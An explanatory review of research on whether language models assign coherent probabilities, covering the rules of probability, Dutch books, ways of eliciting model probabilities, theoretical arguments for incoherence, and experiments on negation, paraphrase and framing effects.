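# How wording and logical form shift the probabilities language models assign to related statements

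## Coherent probabilities and how they are read from a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models, and people ask them how likely it is that a candidate will win, for example, or that a patient has a disease. Suppose someone asks a model about an election for a single seat in two separate conversations. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to "X will be elected" and 0.7 to "someone other than X will be elected". Either number could be reasonable alone, but they cannot both be, because they add up to 1.2 and the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 1.

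Checks of this kind are easy because finding the mistake doesn't require waiting for the election or knowing anything about X. Interpreting the mistake is much harder. The model may have no single estimate of X's chances, or it may have one that the two ways of asking distorted differently.

### The rules

A statement is a sentence that is either true or false. The negation of a statement A, written "not A", is true exactly when A is false. The conjunction "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and the disjunction "A or B" is true when at least one part is. Two statements are logically equivalent if no possible situation makes one true and the other false. For example, "the two doors are not both locked" is equivalent to "at least one of the two doors is unlocked".

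A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 to 1. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a credence from a belief about chances. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France believes it very strongly, but need not believe anything about chances. Philosophers dispute whether language models believe anything, and researchers often apply the word "credence" to models without settling that question.

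The rules for credences follow from a simple picture, which *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) sets out. As far as two statements A and B are concerned, there are four ways the world could be: both true, only A, only B, neither. Give each a share of probability, say 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so that the shares add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total share of the worlds in which it is true. Here A gets 0.5, B gets 0.3, and "A or B", true in three of the four worlds, gets 0.6. Whatever shares one picks, the results obey these rules:

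- Rule 1 (negation): P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Rule 2 (equivalence): if A and B are logically equivalent, P(A) = P(B).
- Rule 3 (conjunction): P(A and B) is no greater than P(A).
- Rule 4 (disjunction): P(A or B) is no less than P(A).
- Rule 5 (addition): P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

Rule 5 holds because adding P(A) to P(B) double-counts the world where both are true; in the example, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.6. Rules 3 and 4 are cases of a more general principle that a statement cannot be more probable than one it entails. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) states this principle alongside Rule 2. Rules 1 and 5 also extend to longer lists. If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities add to 1.

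A set of probabilities is coherent if some distribution of probability over possible worlds produces all of them. The pair 0.5 and 0.7 is incoherent because no distribution produces both.

### The Dutch book

The traditional argument for obeying the rules is that a forecaster who breaks them can be made to lose money whatever happens. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) treats a credence as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes must happen, and a forecaster prices the contracts on them at $0.60 and $0.50. A bettor can sell the forecaster both contracts for $1.10, pay out $1 on the one that comes true, and keep 10 cents. If the prices added up to $0.90, the bettor could make the same 10 cents by buying both contracts. If the forecaster breaks Rule 2 by pricing two equivalent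 contracts differently, the bettor can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, priced at someone's own probabilities and certain to lose them money. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses linear programming to find the largest guaranteed profit from betting against a language model's probabilities. No one actually trades at these probabilities, and the paper uses the profit only to measure how incoherent they are.

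### Four ways to get a number

All this assumes that we have the model's probability for a statement. Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining one, including the wording of the question, the answer format and the surrounding context. The four main methods of elicitation measure different things.

The first is string probability, the probability that the model gives to a sentence as a piece of text. It is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Each factor is at most 1, so long sentences get low probabilities whatever their content, and *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) therefore also computes a measure that adjusts for length. Errors in form lower the probability too. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) approximates the log-probability of an ungrammatical sentence as that of its intended message plus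 a penalty for each error. A popular falsehood can also have a higher string probability than a truth that people seldom write down. The string probabilities of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1, so a model is not incoherent just because they don't. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, contrast reading probabilities directly with prompting the model for a judgment about a sentence.

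Answer-token probability comes from asking. After "Is it the case that A?", the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and the researcher looks at "yes" and "no". Hofweber and colleagues propose the ratio

credence in A = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" gets a probability of 0.6, "no" gets 0.2 and the rest goes to replies such as "As an AI model, I cannot...", the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Using 0.6 itself would count evasions as doubt. In the full version of the proposal, the numerator includes every form of assent ("yeah", "indeed") and the denominator every form of assent or dissent; using only "yes" and "no" is an approximation. The division makes the credences for the two answers to one question add up to 1. But A and "not A" are separate questions, so their "yes" credences need not add up to 1, and Rule 1 can fail.

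A stated probability is a number the model writes out. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, show the model a statement, ask it to reply with only its confidence from 0% to 100%, and average five replies. They also tried a hybrid method that averages the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. For example, if "95" has probability 0.80, "90" has 0.18 and a few other numbers share the remainder, the weighted average is about 94. Stated probabilities tend to be coarse. In an experiment in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), 70% of one model's 960 replies were either 0.05 or 0.95.

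Researchers can bypass a model's answer with a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's internal activity to separate, for instance, true statements from false ones. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half the conclusions did not follow. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe ranked the valid one higher about 96% of the time. Most of that information was already in the model's scores for "yes" and "no". "Yes" always scored higher, but the gap between the two scores ranked such pairs correctly 89% of the time. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

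Probes are not always better than the model's own probabilities. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared an internal measure with the model's probability of "true" as ways of telling right answers from wrong ones. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the internal measure scored 0.93 and the model's probability 0.48. On three ordinary question sets, the internal measure scored 0.91–0.97 and the model's probability 0.93–0.95. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) traced much of the apparent superiority of probes to better calibration on uncertain answers. A probe's output also depends partly on the labels researchers use to train it.

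### How far the channels disagree

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics on mental health among hospital staff and then asked about one employee, Sam. From a list of options for the probability that Sam suffers from anxiety, the model chose the correct 11% with almost complete certainty. When it had to continue a text saying that Sam is "most likely to suffer from", it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99%. The text calls for the most likely condition, not that condition's probability, so the 99% contradicts the 11% less directly than it may seem to. But the most likely condition was burnout, at about 15%, so the model misused the statistics here even though it used them correctly in the multiple-choice question.

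Li and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they asked one model, Qwen3.8-27B, identical questions and measured both its answer-token probabilities and its stated probabilities. Many of the items consisted of a premise and a hypothesis, with three labels of which exactly one applies; "entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The average answer-token probability was 0.11 for the statement that the label is entailment and 0.42 for its negation, which should have been 0.89. Across all 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, the answer-token probabilities added up to about 0.74 on average and the stated probabilities to about 1.05. A study that used only answer-token probabilities would therefore have attributed a bias toward "no" to the model, and one that used only stated probabilities a bias toward "yes". These results come from one mid-sized model,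 and Li and colleagues note that GPT-5 satisfied Rule 1 almost perfectly in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, a comparison with human judges by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills.

Even a single method of reading probabilities from a model may give different values for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five models fixed and changed only the text that preceded them. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, so no simple rescaling would undo the effect.

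### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherence is about whether probabilities are consistent with one another, while accuracy is about how close they come to what happens. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out true.

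A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still very wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. Coherent answers can also be uninformative. With three labels, a model that always answers 1/3 for "it is this label" and 2/3 for "it is not" passes every check that Li and colleagues ran. Conversely, a forecaster who gives 0.1 to an event that does not happen and 0.8 to its negation is incoherent but has a very good Brier score of 0.025.

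Coherence and accuracy are still connected. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better Brier score whatever happens. For example, suppose the forecasts for two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, are changed from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45. The Brier score, where lower is better, improves slightly in both cases, from 0.205 to 0.2025 if the first outcome occurs and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if the second does.

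Calibration doesn't guarantee that probabilities are coherent or that they separate good answers from bad ones. Matta and colleagues describe a predictor that assigns the model's overall accuracy, say 0.7, to every answer. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it gives good and bad answers the same probability. It would also give 0.7 to each of two rival answers to the same question, which is incoherent. In some settings, miscalibration and incoherence occur together. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave single labels an average probability of 0.38, when exactly one label in three was correct. This calibration error is also why the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

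A model can also look coherent merely because it gives every statement a probability near 1. Such a model will seldom break a rule about products, since 1 × 1 = 1. The stated probabilities that Matta and colleagues collected clustered near 1, and they were badly incoherent when the researchers added them up over rival answers.

### When a difference is not an artifact

A syntactic artifact is a change in an elicited probability caused by a statement's form rather than its meaning. Before calling a difference an artifact, a researcher has to show that the two wordings have the logical relation that the coherence rule requires.

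Many people hear "or" as "one or the other but not both". In the earlier example, with shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, that reading gives "A or B" a probability of 0.4, which is lower than the 0.5 for A. This looks like a breach of Rule 4 but is coherent. "Or" can also convey that the speaker does not know which part is true. Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, tested models on sentences such as "the mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball". In some cases the speaker could work out that the ball was yellow, which makes the sentence true but odd. The best models mostly matched human judgments of such sentences, so a low score for a disjunction may reflect how people use "or". (The experiment did not cover the "not both" reading.) Labels that exclude each other, as in the test by Li and colleagues, remove the "not both" ambiguity, because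 both readings then describe the same event.

Negating a forecasting question can change, unnoticed, its resolution criteria, the conditions under which the asker will count the answer as "yes". "Will the treaty be in force by December?" and "Will the treaty have failed by December?" are not opposites, since ratification may still be pending. Similarly, if a court annuls the election, nobody is elected and both statements about it are false, so their probabilities may add up to less than 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.4 would be defensible, but 0.5 and 0.7 would not, because they add up to more than 1.

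A rewording may also carry evidence. Someone who asks whether a bridge is *still* closed presumably has reason to think it was closed before, so a model may be drawing a sensible inference if it gives "the bridge is open" a lower probability after that question than after a neutral one. The rules apply to probabilities based on the same information, and these two questions provide different information. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", which English speakers can take as a leading question.

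A fair test fixes the definitions, states which outcomes are possible, and keeps hints out of the wording. It also measures how much the answers vary when the logical content stays the same. Jev's answers missed Rule 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what Li and colleagues would expect from the variation between identical requests. But the study had no control for ordinary rewording, and two descriptions of the same event, "not X" and "either Y or Z", differed by 0.060. Sensitivity to wording could therefore account for part of the violation.

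Matta and colleagues point out that a broken rule shows either that the model's credences are incoherent or that the measurement does not reflect them. They therefore test paraphrases as well, and attribute the fault to the model if a measure is stable under paraphrase but still breaks the rules. This criterion is sensible, but their main finding does not meet it. They measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. In 31% of cases, a model was more confident on a two-step question than on the second step alone with the first answer supplied. They call this genuine incoherence in the model, but the same measure shifted by 0.163 on average between paraphrases, so the way the questions were asked remains a possible cause.

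## Theoretical reasons to expect incoherence

Several writers have argued that language models will give incoherent probabilities because of how they work or how developers train them. Some of these arguments are about string probabilities, and others are about stated or answer-token probabilities. An argument that is sound for one kind of probability may not apply to the others.

### Length

Suppose a model assigns "It will rain" a probability of 0.001 as the beginning of a text, then assigns 0.05 to "or" as the next word and 0.2 to "snow" after that. "It will rain or snow" then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00001, a hundredth of the probability of the shorter string. Adding words can never raise a string's probability, because no factor can exceed 1. But "it will rain or snow" is at least as likely to be true as "it will rain", so string probabilities read as credences would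 almost always breach Rule 4 (a disjunction is no less probable than either part).

The derivation covers only the beginnings of texts. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) distinguishes the probability that a text begins with a sentence, the probability that the sentence is the whole text, and the probability that the sentence is true. When the full stop is counted as part of the sentence, the longer sentence still tends to be less probable, but this is not guaranteed. If the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.3 after "rain" and 0.6 after "rain or snow", the complete sentences have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.000006, so the shorter one is still more probable. But if the previous sentence was "Forecasters expect one or the other tonight", the model might give a full stop after "rain" only 0.05, and give "or", "snow"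 and the final full stop 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The product of those three is 0.336, which makes the longer sentence nearly seven times as probable as the shorter one.

Correcting for length doesn't turn string probabilities into credences. In the first example, the geometric mean probability per word is 0.1 for both strings, which doesn't indicate which is more likely to be true. What people tend to write about can affect a string's probability even more than grammar does. In an example from *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, the early model GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

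People also have a reason to avoid disjunctions. Merrill and colleagues model speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it. Suppose a speaker knows that it will rain, and a listener gives rain a probability of 0.3 and snow 0.1. "It will rain" raises the listener's probability of rain to 1, but "it will rain or snow" raises it only to 0.75. If each extra word adds 1 unit of effort, and information and effort have equal weight, the speaker chooses the disjunction about a tenth as often as the shorter sentence (0.75 × e⁻² ≈ 0.10).

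Text contains evidence of logical relations between sentences, because a speaker who has said one sentence gains nothing by adding another that it entails. Merrill and colleagues prove that, given ideal string probabilities, one can determine exactly which sentences entail which by comparing how often speakers add or repeat sentences. For four-word sentences, estimating those probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷.

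The length argument does not apply directly to stated probabilities, because in "How likely is it that it will rain or snow?" the extra words are part of the question and the model predicts only the number that follows. Unusual wording might still lead to worse answers. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, tested ten open models on 24,000 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. For Llama-3-70B, the improbability of a question's text did not reliably predict the probability of the right answer.

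Logical form had a separate effect. "A or B" and "if not A, then B" are equivalent in propositional logic. When the premises were "A or B" and the denial of one part, Mixtral 8x7B gave the correct answer, "yes", an average of 96% of the probability it divided between "yes" and "no". When the premises were "if not A, then B" and "not B", it gave "yes" an average of only 2%. The two wordings are similar in length, so length is unlikely to explain the gap.

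### Choosing the most likely number

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that when a model states a probability such as "30%", it is choosing a likely continuation of the text, which is a different task from estimating how likely an event is. The two tasks can have different answers if the model is unsure which number comes next.

Goldstein's example has two events, A and B, that cannot both happen, and a model that divides its probability among three hypotheses about their chances:

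| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. A model that always gives its most likely answer follows hypothesis 1 on A and on B. But it answers 30% on "A or B", because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% and together outweigh hypothesis 1. If the model bets at these prices on contracts that pay $100, it buys A for $30 and B for $40, and sells "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40. A model that picks its answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, is even less coherent, because it can give different probabilities for A each time it is asked.

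The argument's two main assumptions are that related questions draw on the same underlying hypotheses, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, and that every hypothesis has less than half the weight. The less likely hypotheses must also disagree about A and B separately but agree about "A or B", as they do here. Goldstein shows that a model of this kind will give incoherent answers to some sets of questions, though it could still be coherent on any particular set.

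The bottom row of the table is coherent. A researcher who averaged the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities, as Freedman and Toni did with their hybrid method, would get 21%, 25% and 46% from the same model. So all the incoherence in this example comes from how the answer is read. Goldstein replies that a belief has to guide action, and that a language model acts only through its outputs.

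A model could avoid the problem by putting nearly all its probability on one number, such as 21% for A. Goldstein thinks training works against this, because human text contains many different estimates and a model must spread its probability across them to predict the text well. That is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but developers train chatbots further, which Goldstein treats as irrelevant. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such training can change the aim of a model's internal states from fidelity to the training text to truth. If a developer rewarded forecasts by their Brier score, the model's best replies would be the weighted averages, because the average minimizes the expected squared error. "Never" therefore seems too strong for models trained further in this way.

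Goldstein also makes an exception for questions within one conversation. If the model can see that it has already answered 30% and 40%, it can work out that "A or B" must be 70%. Reasoning before answering should help in a similar way, although Goldstein does not discuss it. A model can write down several hypotheses and average them, which leaves only one likely answer. But in a separate conversation it may start from different hypotheses, so its answers can still be inconsistent. A tool could prevent this, for example by storing the model's probabilities for A and B and adding them whenever someone asks about "A or B". The argument is strongest for models that answer immediately and in separate conversations. Questions were asked separately in the forecasting studies that Goldstein cites.

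### "Not" as an ordinary word

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Nicholas Asher and Swarnadeep Bhar attribute incoherence to the way models process logical words. A model represents a text through weighted sums over its tokens, and "not" enters these sums like any other word, although Rule 1 requires the negation of a statement with probability p to have probability 1 − p. They call an output a strong hallucination if the model gives it a probability far from any that a coherent distribution could give it. They set out to prove that every model whose outputs follow its string probabilities must have strong hallucinations.

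The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1. If any other string has a probability above 0, "It is raining" and "It is not raining" must together get less than 1, which breaks Rule 1. Logic also requires every statement of the form "not both Q and not Q" to have a probability of 1, but there are many such statements and only one string can have a probability of 1.

Both steps treat string probabilities as credences, and they hold however the model represents "not". Even a perfect model of what careful logicians write would fail the same test, because logicians write many different sentences. The proof also doesn't show that a model will write anything false, since "It is not raining" can be true and the most probable reply even if its string probability is tiny.

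The shortfall also disappears when only two answers are possible. Asher and Bhar gave BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models, contexts such as "there was no red car" and asked whether there was a red car. After training on question answering, the large versions of both made no mistakes. Asher and Bhar suggest the models treated the task as a choice between two mutually exclusive answers, which approximates the logic of "not".

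They also argue that a long chain of valid reasoning must eventually go wrong because its probability falls with each step. At 0.99 per step, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 0.37. But what the model writes next depends on the probability of the next step given the chain so far, which can stay at 0.99, and some of the remaining 0.01 may go to other valid steps. The chain's falling probability therefore doesn't show that errors accumulate. They would accumulate if each step carried some risk of being invalid, which is likely enough in practice.

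The claim about representation has better evidence. When Asher and Bhar had RoBERTa fill in a missing word, it gave the same word for a sentence and its negation in 32 of 51 cases. BERT did so in 30, completing both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ..." and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a ..." with "school". Training on question answering reduced the counts to 10 and 17. So adding "not" often made no difference to these models' answers, but training made this happen less often without changing how the models combine words.

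The remedy is to subtract the model's probability for the positive sentence from 1, instead of running the model on the negated sentence. If the model completes "The capital of France is ..." with Paris at 0.8, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05, then "is not Paris" gets 0.2, "is not Toulouse" 0.85 and "is not Marseille" 0.95. These values measure how likely each statement is to be true. They add up to 2, so they are no longer probabilities of the next word. This method eliminated the matching completions for positive and negated sentences. It also raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 71% to 80% and from 43% to 72% on two sets of questions, with negations added, about whether one sentence follows from another.

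The subtraction guarantees Rule 1, but any error about the positive sentence carries over to its negation. The procedure must also identify which words "not" applies to. "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" denies that he was asleep, not that he had blue shoes. On the first set of questions, given correct answers for all the positive sentences, the procedure was right 94% of the time when it accounted for this and 85% when it applied "not" to the whole sentence.

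### Training text by authors who disagree

Hofweber and colleagues point out that people contradict one another in the text models learn from, so there is no reason to expect a model that learned this text well to be coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows that disagreement leads to incoherence when the people who disagree also write differently, but not on its own.

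Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. Author 1 always writes that a certain bridge is safe, and author 2 always writes that it isn't. Author 1 writes formally with probability (1 + r)/2 and informally with probability (1 − r)/2, and author 2 does the reverse. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how well style identifies the author. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal text is by author 1 is

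½ × (1 + r)/2 ÷ [½ × (1 + r)/2 + ½ × (1 − r)/2] = (1 + r)/2,

because the sum in square brackets is ½. For an informal text it is (1 − r)/2. A model that had learned the text perfectly would give "the bridge is safe" these same probabilities, since only author 1 writes that it is.

With r = 0.2, the model gives "the bridge is safe" a probability of 0.6 when asked formally and 0.4 when asked informally. It is coherent within each style, since it gives "the bridge is not safe" 0.4 when asked formally and 0.6 when asked informally, so the two probabilities sum to 1. But a bettor can sell the model a $1 contract on the bridge's safety for 60 cents in a formal conversation and buy one back for 40 cents in an informal one. The payouts cancel whether or not the bridge is safe, and the bettor keeps 20 cents. In general, the profit is r dollars. If r were 0, both prices would be 50 cents and the bettor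 would gain nothing, although the authors would disagree just as much.

This profit comes from buying one contract and selling one. The paper's experiments found such gaps between question formats in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The experiments let the bettor trade only one contract in total, half on each side, so the same gap counts as 0.1.

A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove the incoherence, because the model in the theorem already predicts the text perfectly. Training on text scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the answers to the same question asked in two styles.

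A model that predicts authors well will answer users inconsistently, because it treats style as evidence about who is writing. One can object that this is not a mistake, since style is such evidence and a good reasoner uses evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this for the training text but replies that a user who asks a question is not one of its authors. The user chooses a language or an answer format freely, and that choice is no evidence about the bridge.

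The reply is convincing when the choice is between "yes or no" and "true or false". It is weaker when people's wording depends on what they know. A question in technical language about cracks in the bridge may well come from an engineer who has seen some, and the model could reasonably treat the wording as evidence. The theorem covers only training to predict text, and later training could reward a model for giving the same answer in every format, so the size of the effect in chatbots has to be measured by experiment.

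### The difficulty of full coherence

Even a reasoner with ideal training would face a computational obstacle to coherence. Thirty unrelated statements can be true or false in over a billion combinations. Deciding whether any distribution over such combinations fits a given set of probabilities is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of statements, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is hard even when every statement has a probability of 1. These probabilities are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together, and deciding that is a standard NP-hard problem.

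Small groups of statements are easy to check for coherence, but a model's probabilities can pass every such check and still be incoherent as a whole. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to each of three statements about a party: exactly one of Ann and Ben will come, exactly one of Ben and Cara will come, and exactly one of Ann and Cara will come. Any two of these probabilities are coherent together. But at most two of the three statements can be true, so coherent probabilities for them would add up to at most 2, and these add up to 2.7.

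Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited resources, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level of complexity. This is a reasonable expectation for a reasoner whose probabilities must also reflect evidence, but hardness alone doesn't make incoherence unavoidable. A reasoner could imagine one complete state of the world and assign 1 to everything true in it and 0 to everything else. Its probabilities would be perfectly coherent and take little effort to produce, but they would be useless as forecasts. Hardness also doesn't explain failures of Rule 1, because checking that two numbers add up to 1 takes almost no effort.

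### Testable predictions

If "It will rain or snow" has a lower string probability than "It will rain" because it is longer, then adding words that don't change the meaning ("It is the case that it will rain") should usually lower the string probability about as much, after adjusting for how common the added words are. The probabilities a model states when asked should fall far less, if at all. If stated probabilities fall for disjunctions but not for equally long paraphrases of a single statement, the cause must be something about "or".

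If Goldstein's argument is right, incoherence should be worst on questions where the model spreads its probability over several numbers. The incoherence should shrink when researchers average those numbers, or when they ask all the questions in one conversation. The argument does not explain any incoherence that remains after averaging.

A model that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same probability. The two would add up to more than 1 when that probability is above 0.5 and to less than 1 when it is below 0.5. A general bias toward "yes" would instead push the sum above 1 in both cases. If the word "not" is responsible for the error, replacing "not locked" with "unlocked" should bring the sum closer to 1.

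Dragonevskiy's theorem predicts gaps between formats on questions where writers disagree and the two sides write differently, and little or no gap where everyone agrees. Each style should shift the answer toward what people who write that way tend to believe, so the gaps should have a consistent direction, unlike noise from ordinary rewording. They should also persist in larger models unless training rewards agreement between formats.

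The hardness result suggests that violations will become more common as a test links more statements together. Dragonevskiy uses it to predict that a model trained to be coherent on pairs of statements will also do better on new pairs, but not on rules that connect three statements.

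## Controlled experiments on negation and paraphrase

Researchers can measure the effect of one feature of the wording by asking two questions that differ only in that feature. Negation suits this method well because Rule 1 specifies what the two probabilities should add up to. If the total is wrong, the model may have failed to account for "not", or it may be biased toward the word "yes" or "no", or toward whichever answer option comes last. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes with a single pair of questions.

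### Stated probabilities

Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o write claims of uncertain truth and the negation of each. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They checked the pairs by hand and kept 517. They used 117 of these to choose among four prompts and the other 400 to test seven models. GPT-4o answered only 100 because it cost more to run.

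All seven models often broke Rule 1, which requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 100%. The sum differed from 100% by more than 15 percentage points in 46% of pairs for GPT-4o, 45% for GPT-4o mini and about 90% for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-4o, it differed by more than 5 points in 82% of pairs.

Each probability was the average of five replies, so a few stray replies cannot explain such frequent misses. Results were similar with the hybrid method, where 52% of pairs for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o mini missed by more than 15 points. Goldstein's argument about picking the most likely number may explain part of the incoherence in single replies, but it does not explain these misses, because they remain after averaging.

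Telling the models to think step by step made little difference, but the prompt still told them to reply with only a score, so they may not have reasoned at all. Freedman and Toni report how far the totals were from 100%, but not whether they were too high or too low. They also did not reword the claims without negating them, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from rewording alone.

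The study also compared each claim with a more specific and a more general version. GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability in 66% of pairs and the more general one a higher probability in 74%. These figures may understate the model's consistency, because ties counted as errors and models tend to answer in round numbers.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, recorded the direction of the misses as well as their size. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as one about a student who has prepared for an exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. In separate requests, they asked 16 models for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student does not pass, and repeated each question five to ten times. The two probabilities added up to more than 100% on average for 14 of the models:

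| Average total | Models |
|---|---|
| 117% | GLM-4.7-Flash |
| 113% | Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4 mini |
| 112% | Mistral Large |
| 111% | Qwen3-235B |
| 110% | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-Next-80B, Mistral Small |
| 106% | GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 105% | Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.5-Air |
| 104% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 95% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 92% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Cho and Koshiyama add the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation, calling a total above 100% optimism and a total below 100% pessimism. These names are misleading because swapping the two probabilities leaves the total unchanged. In one pair, GPT-5.4 gave 72% to passing the exam and 20% to not passing. The total of 92% counts as pessimistic, but it would be the same if the model had given 20% to passing and 72% to not passing.

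The labels don't fit the separate averages well either. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave success 50% on average and failure 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 48% and 56%, yet both count as optimistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave success 43% and failure 49%. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the model underestimates success and is nearly right about failure, but this assumes that the correct average is 50%. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody can tell which of the two answers is wrong.

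A total above 100% shows that a model gives too much probability, on average, to whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4's totals clustered around 110%, with a standard deviation of 7 points, even though Cho and Koshiyama designed the scenarios so that reasonable estimates range from 20% to 80%. This suggests that the model has a general tendency to affirm rather than that it ignores "not", which would put totals far above 100% for likely outcomes and far below 100% for unlikely ones.

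Random noise from rewording cannot explain the gap, because it would mostly cancel out over 60 scenarios. The models could also handle complements when they were given a number. For example, when a scenario stated that 25% of applicants get in, the two answers added up to exactly 100%. The gap appeared only when the models had to estimate the probability themselves.

Training after the text-prediction stage can change the direction of the gap between the total and 100%. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models, trained only to predict text, with their chat versions. Further training lowered the total in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. The lower total removed the gap in Qwen3-14B, where it fell from 116% to 100%, but widened the gap in Qwen3-1.7B, where it fell from 88% to 79%. About 40% of the replies from the two larger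 Llama base models were unusable, so the figures for those pairs are less certain.

### Judgments about what someone should do

Larger effects of negation appear in a study of decisions, which involves no probabilities of events. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas. In one of them, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he knows of a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

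- They should rob the store to pay for the surgery.
- They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery.
- They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store.
- They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store.

Elkins and Chun count agreeing with a positive proposal, or disagreeing with a negative one, as endorsing the action. Eight small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, endorsed the action 29% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 80% of the time when it used "should not". The rates were 25% and 40% for eight American commercial models, and 31% and 27% for seven Chinese ones.

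The 80% endorsement rate under "should not" means that the small models disagreed with that proposal 80% of the time. They also disagreed with the "should" proposal 71% of the time. Elkins and Chun suggest that these models attend to "rob the store" and ignore "not". Such a model would treat both proposals as proposals to rob the store and disagree with both. But a model that tended to answer "disagree" would do the same, and so would one that favored the last option, since every prompt put "agree" before "disagree". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

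Disagreeing with both proposals can be consistent. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a related audit, concedes that its own two statements are, strictly speaking, contraries: they can both be false but cannot both be true. Someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required can reject both "they should" and "they should not". Rule 1 therefore has no direct counterpart here.

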